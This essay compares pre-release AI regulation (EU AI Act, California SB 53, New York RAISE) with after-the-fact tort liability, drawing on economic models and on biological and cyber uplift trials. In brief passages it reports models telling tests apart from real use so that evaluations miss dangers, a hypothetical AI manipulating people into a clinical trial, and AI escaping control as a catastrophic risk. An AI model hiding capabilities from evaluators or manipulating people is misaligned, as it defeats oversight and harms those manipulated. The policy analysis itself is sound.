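# Predicting harm from AI before deployment and attributing it afterward

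## The two questions and the laws that ask them

Governments can address harm from artificial intelligence (AI) before or after it happens. Ex-ante regulation sets rules that a developer must satisfy before or while releasing a system, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Ex-post liability is a duty to pay for harm that has already happened, which the injured person usually enforces by suing. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists the choice between preventing harm and responding to it first among seven factors in the design of AI laws. The two approaches require different evidence.

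In an invented case, a man who has lost his job spends his nights talking to a general-purpose chatbot. Over several weeks he writes that he is thinking of harming himself. Most replies urge him to call a friend or a crisis line, but one night, far into a long conversation, a reply treats his plan as reasonable. Two days later he is in hospital with a permanent injury. Real suits resemble this case. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* among the first major batch of injury suits over foundation models, the broadly trained models on which chatbots run.

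A month before this chatbot's release, a regulator would have wanted to know how likely such an injury was, whereas a court hearing the man's claim needs to know whether the chatbot's behaviour caused his injury.

### A rate and a counterfactual

The regulator's question is about conversations that have not happened yet. Nobody could have predicted this man's bad night, so at most someone could have estimated a rate. The expected number of extra injuries is roughly N × p × h, where N is the number of conversations with users in distress, p is the chance of an encouraging reply in each conversation, and h is how much such a reply raises the chance of injury. If N is ten million, p is 1 in 100,000 and h is 2 percentage points (all made-up figures), the developer should expect a hundred encouraging replies and two extra injuries. A laboratory test can help estimate only p, and only if the test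 conversations resemble real ones. Estimating N requires forecasts of use, and estimating h requires studies of people.

By the time the man sues, the reply is in the chat log, so its probability no longer matters to causation. The court needs to know what would have happened to him that week if the reply had been different, which nobody can observe. The reply may have caused his injury even if it turns up only once in 100,000 conversations, or made no difference to him even if it is very common. Inference from his case to the rate is just as weak, since a regulator can conclude little from one proven injury except that the rate is above zero.

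Two kinds of test bear on the regulator's question. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it or its user tries. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, and how often, in a given kind of situation. Capability evaluations suit cases where a user wants help with a weapon, because that user will keep trying until the model helps or proves unable to. They are almost useless in the man's case, because any fluent model can produce a sentence that endorses a bad plan. The relevant measure there is how often a model does so unasked, at the end of a long conversation with someone in his state.

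Courts' basic tool is but-for causation, which tests whether the harm would have happened without the act. Where the science is in doubt, lawyers separate general causation, whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm in a population, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. The civil standard of proof in American courts is "more likely than not", a probability above one half.

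General causation can be established even when specific causation is not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 in every 10,000 distressed users would suffer an injury without the chatbot and 14 do with it, and that the chatbot prevents no injuries. This establishes general causation, because the chatbot causes four additional injuries. But ten of the fourteen injured people would have been injured anyway, and the totals don't identify the other four. For an injured user about whom the court knows nothing else, the probability that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot is 4 in 14, or about 29 percent, so the claim fails. The man therefore needs evidence about himself, such as the log, the timing and his history, to raise that probability above one half.

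What else a plaintiff must prove depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it caused even if it took all due care. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure, not just its product, caused the harm. For negligence, the court therefore has to compare what happened with a counterfactual in which the chatbot exists but its developer took reasonable care.

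Suppose the man argues that the developer should have tested long conversations. He then has to show that the test would probably have exposed the fault, that a careful developer would have fixed it, that the fixed chatbot would have replied differently that night, and that he would then not have been injured. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all four together are only 41 percent likely. A developer can be careless, and its chatbot can contribute to an injury, even if the carelessness made no difference.

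### Testing duties as of December 2026

Of the main ex-ante laws, the European Union's AI Act has the most direct testing duty. Its obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

Article 55 places the duty on providers of models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits them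 to evaluating propensities as well as capabilities, and to serious elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance in a test. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

It is debatable whether any of this applies to the man's case. The Act defines systemic risk partly by effects on public health or safety that can spread at scale. A pattern of encouraging distressed users across millions of conversations might meet that definition, but a single injury would not.

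The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as 高 reported.

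California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they use outside assessors and how the results affect the decision to release a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of third-party involvement.

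Under the act, the developer writes its own framework and the state holds it to that framework. The act doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. A company that breaks its framework or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law).

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Its testing duties are nearly word for word the same as California's, but New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The state opened registration for large developers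 in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a new enforcement team the same month.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). All of the state laws could be short-lived, because Senate negotiators were working in September on a federal bill that would override them, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

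The state laws' light touch is defensible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But this approach leaves the quality of the test largely up to the developer. A weak evaluation would seem to satisfy both statutes if it were honestly summarised and consistent with a vague framework.

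The man's injury also falls outside both laws. Each defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A thousand users, each hurt after a separate conversation, would probably not count as a single incident. So the American ex-ante laws direct testing mainly at dangerous capabilities and mass disasters, while the suits now in court are about how chatbots behaved toward individual people.

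### What a plaintiff must prove

The man would therefore sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let injured people seek compensation. The text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of the act but preserves every remedy they have under existing law, including tort claims. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link from the breach to the injury, and an injury of a kind the law compensates.

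Duty is probably the easiest part of the claim for him to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including developers, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm to others. The duty is narrower for purely emotional injury, so a user who was only terrified by the same reply would have a weaker claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty for emotional injury where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

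Tests from before the release become relevant again when a court considers breach, meaning whether the developer took reasonable care. To decide what reasonable care was, courts look at precedent, expert opinion, industry standards and safety statutes. Falling short of an industry standard counts heavily against a defendant. So does violating a statute, but only if the statute was designed to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred. It is therefore doubtful that a violation of SB 53, a law about mass catastrophe, would help a single injured chatbot user. Courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

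Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a malfunction rule from product law because outsiders can rarely see what a developer did or failed to do. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly defied legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of breach. The plaintiff would not have to argue about the developer's testing practices, but would still have to show that the malfunction caused the injury.

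Van der Merwe and colleagues expect plaintiffs to struggle to prove causation, which means connecting a developer's actions to a model's behaviour and then to a particular harm. Their example is a victim of stolen bank credentials who may never learn that AI was involved. Chatbot users can show AI's involvement more easily because the conversation is itself a record. They will have more difficulty showing that the chatbot's words caused an injury that also depended on their own decision.

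That difficulty also matters legally, because courts usually refuse compensation for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. They may also treat an unforeseeable act by someone else as breaking the chain of causation, and the developer will presumably argue that the man's own act broke it. His best answer would be a pre-release test that showed encouraging replies at a measurable rate. The regulator's number therefore does matter in court, as evidence of what the developer knew. This gives developers a reason not to run such tests, and Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks.

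Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but American plaintiffs cannot count on it. Courts reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are slow to add to the list. Product liability is partly strict, and the mix of standards varies by state. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a "product", and the most common answer was that it is not, unless it comes inside a physical object. The first chatbot suits are now testing that answer, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

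### Criteria for judging the evidence

For either purpose, four criteria distinguish a method that a regulator or a court could rely on from one that is only promising.

A method is valid if it measures what the legal question depends on. A carefully run test of short, scripted conversations may still misrepresent what happens in the third hour of a real one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities before release. For evidence about a past injury, validity depends on whether the comparison separates the effect of the behaviour at issue from the effects of everything else in the person's life.

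A method's error rate is how often it gives the wrong answer, measured separately for false alarms and misses. False alarms keep useful systems off the market or make blameless developers pay damages, while misses allow harmful systems to be released or leave injured people uncompensated. Misses are likely when the harmful behaviour is rare. If the true rate of encouraging replies is 1 in 100,000, a developer that samples 10,000 independent test conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none, yet ten million real conversations would produce about a hundred.

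Coverage means the range of harms, systems and people for which a method works. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons doesn't measure the risk to despairing users, and a result for one model may not apply to the next version. Legal coverage also has gaps, because the California and New York definitions depend on training compute. California's SB 53 directs the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

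The last criterion is who can obtain the evidence. Developers hold the models, the test results and most of the logs. The AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they keep the unredacted versions for five years. Both states also exempt safety-incident reports from public-records requests. The man has his own copy of the conversation, but he needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to get the test results and the model as it was that night.

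## What economic theory says each regime needs to know

Economists have long studied the closely related question of when a society should rely on regulation and when on liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors in this choice: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each regime costs to run.

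Liability leaves decisions about care to the party that creates the risk, so it works well when that party understands the risk better than the government does. It works badly when that party can't pay for the harm it does, because it can lose no more than it owns. It also works badly when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace, slow to appear or spread too thinly to justify a lawsuit. Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, since courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check everyone.

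A tree felled onto a neighbour's garage is a good candidate for liability, because no regulator could know how likely that particular accident was, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects are better candidates for regulation, because the losses can exceed any firm's assets and a cancer patient may never learn what caused the disease. Shavell thought the law broadly followed this pattern.

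Some AI harms are better handled by liability and others by regulation. The developer in the chatbot case could probably afford to compensate one man, so the main doubt is whether he could win. A developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of a cyberattack might never identify the model. This gives some support to the American practice of using statutes for mass disasters and courts for individual injuries. It is less clear whether developers or regulators know the risk better. Developers know their own models best, but a regulator that sees several developers' results might spot a danger common to all of them.

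### A model of care

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three considerations into a small model. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. Society wants it to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the party minimises something smaller:

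x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here h is the harm, q is the chance that the victim sues, and y is the value of the party's assets. The party acts as though an accident would cost it q × min(h, y), so it takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets. For AI, q is better read as the chance that a victim sues and wins.

A regulator can avoid both problems by requiring a level of care, but it can't see each party's h. The best uniform standard is the care that would suit the average risk, which is too much for the safer parties and too little for the more dangerous ones.

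An invented example shows how evidence changes the comparison. A developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10), which is Shavell's accident curve rescaled to millions of dollars. Half of developers have a milder model that would cause $200 million of harm in an accident, and half have a dangerous model that would cause $1.8 billion. Each developer knows which model it has and can pay for all the harm it causes. The regulator knows only that the average harm from an accident is $1 billion, unless it has a test that distinguishes the two models.

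| Regime | Care, milder model ($m) | Care, dangerous model ($m) | Average cost of care plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 30.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Liability, 25% chance of paying | 16.1 | 38.1 | 67.1 |
| Liability, 50% chance of paying | 23.0 | 45.0 | 54.0 |
| Uniform standard | 46.1 | 46.1 | 56.1 |
| Standard based on a test that is right 90% of the time | usually 35.8 | usually 51.0 | 53.4 |

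When victims win a quarter of the time, the uniform standard is cheaper than liability. If better evidence of causation raises their chances to half, liability becomes cheaper. If the regulator then acquires the 90 percent test, regulation is cheaper again. Attribution and prediction affect care in the same way in this model, because a developer that expects to pay half the time takes exactly as much care as one whose regulator underestimates the harm by half.

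All of this follows from the algebra except the 25, 50 and 90 percent figures, and the ranking depends on those figures. The example also leaves out successful suits against developers who caused no harm.

Better attribution can't remove the limit that a developer's assets place on what it can pay. If each developer in the example owned only $600 million and was certain to have to pay for harm it caused, the average cost would still be about $55 million, which is more than the cost of the standard based on the test.

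### Using both regimes

Shavell found that using both regimes is often best because they fail for different reasons. The regulator's standard raises care among parties that liability barely affects. Liability leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability.

In his example, the possible harms run from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard drops to $70 and affects only parties whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. If parties have $60,000 in assets and victims sue 50 percent of the time, the best standard returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing. So liability is worth adding to regulation only if it is fairly strong.

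*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. In its model, the firm can pay damages and its victims do sue, but the firm doesn't know how much care a court will later consider reasonable.

In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed that this uncertainty can lead a firm to take too little care or too much. The firm pays the full cost of extra care but benefits from the reduction in harm only if a court would have found it negligent, which encourages too little care. Extra care also lowers the chance that the firm will be found negligent and have to pay all the damages, which encourages too much. The firm takes too little care when the uncertainty is great and too much when it is slight.

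On the accident curve from the table, ideal care for a model that would cause $1 billion of harm is $46 million. A developer spends about $48 million if it expects the court's standard to fall anywhere within $5 million of that figure with equal probability, and about $44 million if the range is $20 million either way. Weak attribution distorts spending much more, since a developer with a 25 percent chance of paying would spend only $32 million.

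A regulatory minimum helps when uncertainty has made firms too careless. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that the minimum should be set below the ideal level of care, because liability will push firms above the minimum. If firms are already too careful, a minimum makes things worse. They gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of little. Frontier AI looks much more like genetic engineering, because courts have only begun to say what reasonable care is.

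The result about the minimum assumes that firms revise their expectations of courts in a particular way once a standard exists. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, called the general argument a conjecture and completed it by adding a premise they described as mild.

This theory probably doesn't justify California's and New York's light regulation, because it supports a low minimum standard and those laws may set none.

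### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan applies the asset limit to AI using the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion. The developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion for the first release and $50 billion for the second. Under strict liability the developer has no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would cost it everything it owns.

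Negligence gives the developer some reason to choose the safer release. Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion and a court would find it negligent with 50 percent probability after the safer release and 90 percent after the riskier one. Its expected loss is then $4 billion for the safer release and $7.2 billion for the riskier one, so it would give up as much as $3.2 billion in profit to choose the safer one. Ramakrishnan counts this incentive as an advantage of negligence over strict liability. It is, but it is small compared with the $40 billion difference that the choice makes to everyone else.

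Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how weak the incentive can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk of the catastrophe, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5 percent, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1 percent. He argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose advanced or comprehensive precautions.

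That seems wrong for the comprehensive option, at least for a developer that cares only about money. With basic precautions, its expected loss is at most 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million. It might spend another $40 million on advanced precautions to avoid that loss. Comprehensive precautions would reduce expected harm by $1.8 billion, but the developer would not spend another $190 million on them, even if they guaranteed victory in court.

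Negligence also works here only if the court can tell how much each precaution reduced the risk of a harm that may never have happened before, and a regulator would need much the same evidence. Ramakrishnan accepts that insolvency remains a severe problem under negligence. He adds that a developer already facing ruinous claims might take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay them, which is one of his main reasons for also wanting ex-ante regulation.

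### Incentives to avoid evidence

Shavell's model treats q as fixed, but a developer can influence its own chance of having to pay, for example by choosing how to release an AI model. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it privately. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will then find it harder to show which model the attacker used. Requiring proof of causation can therefore give developers an incentive to choose the riskier release.

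The effect could be large. As a made-up example, if publishing the weights cut the chance of a successful claim from 50 percent to 5 percent, attacks would have to become more than ten times as likely for the developer's expected payments to rise. Developers also have other reasons to publish weights, such as enabling independent safety research.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law discourages open release, because a court might consider the release itself careless. But a victim who sues for negligence must still link the attack to the model, unless courts relax the proof of causation.

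Developers can also decline to look for risks. A bad test result shows what the company knew, may help a plaintiff prove causation, and can expose the company to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve this, because juries would still punish a company that knew of the risk, and evidence that the product causes harm would cost the company more when the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

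*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring firms to disclose what they learn about their products' risks can discourage them from testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a firm earns 10 if customers know it is safe, 2 if they know it is dangerous and 5 if they know that nobody has tested it. If disclosure is mandatory, a test raises the firm's expected earnings from 5 to 6. If disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or hasn't tested, so a silent firm earns, say, 4. A test then raises expected earnings from 4 to 7, because the firm can publish good news and hide bad news. A firm whose test costs 2 will therefore test only if disclosure is voluntary.

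The duty to disclose can therefore leave the public with less information. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society when firms face negligence liability or no liability. The problem would disappear if the government could also require the right amount of testing. This makes Europe's duty to test look safer than California's duty to publish. However, the model covers risks to customers, who may not react much to a danger that falls on strangers.

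Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm. This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's pessimism because Polinsky and Shavell assume that the firm always pays for the harm it causes, so a test result can't make it more likely to pay. The developer in Ramakrishnan's account often avoids paying because there isn't enough proof, and the test may supply it.

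The direction of these incentives follows from the assumptions, but their size in AI is a guess. Ramakrishnan draws on litigation over toxic substances and other dangerous products. Testing can also help a defendant. In its answer to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI relied on its pre-release testing, including tests related to users' mental health. Legal protection for test results might change the balance of incentives.

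### Weil's case for strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil, the strongest advocate of liability in this debate, argues in *The case for AI liability* (2025) that liability can work even though experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to estimate the risk before it can write a sensible rule, and if the estimate is wrong, the rule will be too strict or too lax. A court only has to make the developer pay for harm that has occurred, so if AI turns out to be safe, developers pay little.

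Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, formally compared liability with a tax on risky activity and found that liability does not require the state to determine expected harm, though its incentives weaken when injurers escape suit.

Under liability, though, the developer still has to estimate the risk, and a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe will take little care under any liability rule. In one version of Shavell's earlier model, only the regulator knows the true size of part of the harm, which the parties expect to be $10,000. If that part is really $20,000, the best regulatory standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the parties are already careful enough and the best standard is zero. Disagreement about AI risk therefore favours liability only if developers' own estimates are reasonably good, which is an empirical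 matter.

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to apply negligence narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have sufficed. Similarly, he expects courts to examine whether an AI developer used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the whole risk, including the risk to people who never chose to use its product.

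Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason why a court couldn't treat the release of an AI model the same way. Both sides are predicting how courts will behave.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they capture only part of the benefits. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might stop its model from answering useful questions. The standard reply is to subsidise the benefits, but he answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain by blocking those particular answers. His argument seems right as economics, but we don't know how much useful behaviour strict liability would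 suppress.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses to address catastrophes that no developer could pay for. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part. Participants who suffer side effects could recover their own losses, plus an amount for the much larger disaster that the same fault might have caused.

How much harm punitive damages can cover depends on how common near misses are. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most M, and n near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe costing up to n × M. If M is $10 billion, for example, they could cover $10 trillion of harm with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with 10. Weil acknowledges that if near misses are rare, governments may instead have to approve AI systems before release, as the United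 States does with drugs.

The proposal also gives up part of liability's main advantage, because for the largest harms a court would need to forecast something that hasn't happened, just as a regulator does. Weil accepts that courts would have to estimate the size of the catastrophe risk to set damages, and that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm a system might do in order to set insurance requirements. He expects both to need better model evaluations.

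## Capability tests and trials of human uplift

Developers already evaluate their most capable models, mainly for risks from weapons and cyberattacks, to decide how to release them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. These frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments, under which the developer adds specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability.

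### From threat scenario to release decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model published in April 2026, shows how such a commitment works for biological weapons.

Anthropic starts from a threat scenario. A model crosses the company's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

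Evaluators can't test either scenario directly, so they choose tasks that stand in for parts of it. Anthropic used virology questions, long computer-based design tasks, and sessions in which specialists probed the model for help. It also ran a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

To elicit the model's capabilities, Anthropic tested a version without its usual safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. The company also gave the model search and research tools, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest automated score from several versions.

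For each task, Anthropic had set a level of performance that it would consider notable:

| Task | Notable level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average expert score | 0.574 |
| Two long design tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Specialists' rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 2 |
| Critical errors in biologists' protocols, out of 18 | Below 1.8 | 4.3 |

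The model reached the notable level on everything except the protocol trial, where it fell far short. These levels are only part of the evidence a company officer weighs in making the decision. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed CB-1 but applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

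So the developer added the safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. A developer can also vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. The generally available form has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

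### What success and failure imply

A capability test helps estimate how much a model could raise each attacker's chance of success, but not how many people will attack. If the model fails a task that attackers must complete, even when testers try hard to draw out its best performance, it can't help attackers much with that task, however many there are. Failure therefore puts an upper limit on the risk, as long as attackers can't get more out of the model than the testers did.

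Success is harder to interpret, because the resulting harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model triples an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If 1,000 people try each year, successful attacks rise on average from one a year to three, but if only ten try, they rise from one a century to three. The test result is the same in both cases. It also doesn't measure how much damage an attack does or whether access to the model will lead more people to try.

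The choice of task also matters. Making a biological weapon requires some knowledge of virology, but that knowledge is far from enough. A model's failure on virology questions was therefore quite reassuring. Models now beat experts on such questions, which is only weak evidence that they are dangerous, but it means the questions are no longer of much use for ruling danger out.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of cyber risk, each starting from an estimate of the risk with little or no use of AI. The models use benchmark scores to estimate how many attackers there will be, how often they will attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they will do. Cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models to produce estimates for others. This approach makes the assumptions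 explicit, but estimating harm from benchmark scores still requires judgement.

### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial replaces part of that judgement with a measurement by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. In explaining its early trials, Anthropic argued that the comparison group should use the most accessible alternative to AI, which was the internet. Such trials were rare until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers had reported one, and its groups had 8 to 10 people.

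Written tests had suggested that the effect would be large. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten novices alternated between having AI models and only the internet, while the other 47 worked under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

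The largest laboratory trial had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading AI models. Participants spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

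AI may still have helped. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The trial clearly contradicts only the prediction that about a quarter of the AI group would succeed. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

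Still, the effect looks much smaller than one would expect from written tests. Ratios of accuracy and of completed tasks aren't directly comparable, but a fourfold gain in the laboratory seems unlikely. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Models also frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task.

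OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 devised changes that made a DNA-cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This result is a reason to worry more about users with some training, but no public trial seems to have measured AI's effect on experienced biologists in a laboratory.

The closest evidence comes from the protocol trial in Anthropic's system card. Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The groups were small and worked under somewhat different conditions, and nobody had to carry out a protocol.

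Comparing a new model with older ones is important for both regulators and courts. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what the new model adds to those already available. A court applying but-for causation would ask what the attacker could have done without the new model, and the attacker might have managed the same attack with last year's.

### Uplift trials in cybersecurity

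RAND, a research institute, ran a large cybersecurity trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. The estimated effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised completion by an estimated 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

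This result was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself, on the same challenges. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Writing the prompts required no meaningful cyber knowledge.

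The human participants had used 2025 models as chatbots, so the retest changed both the model and the software around it, and it can't show which change mattered more. The distinction makes little difference to a regulator, because a null result from January would have been a poor guide to what a novice could do in June.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent (Claude Code with a DeepSeek model), while the other had no AI. Over eight hours, people with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for people without it. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

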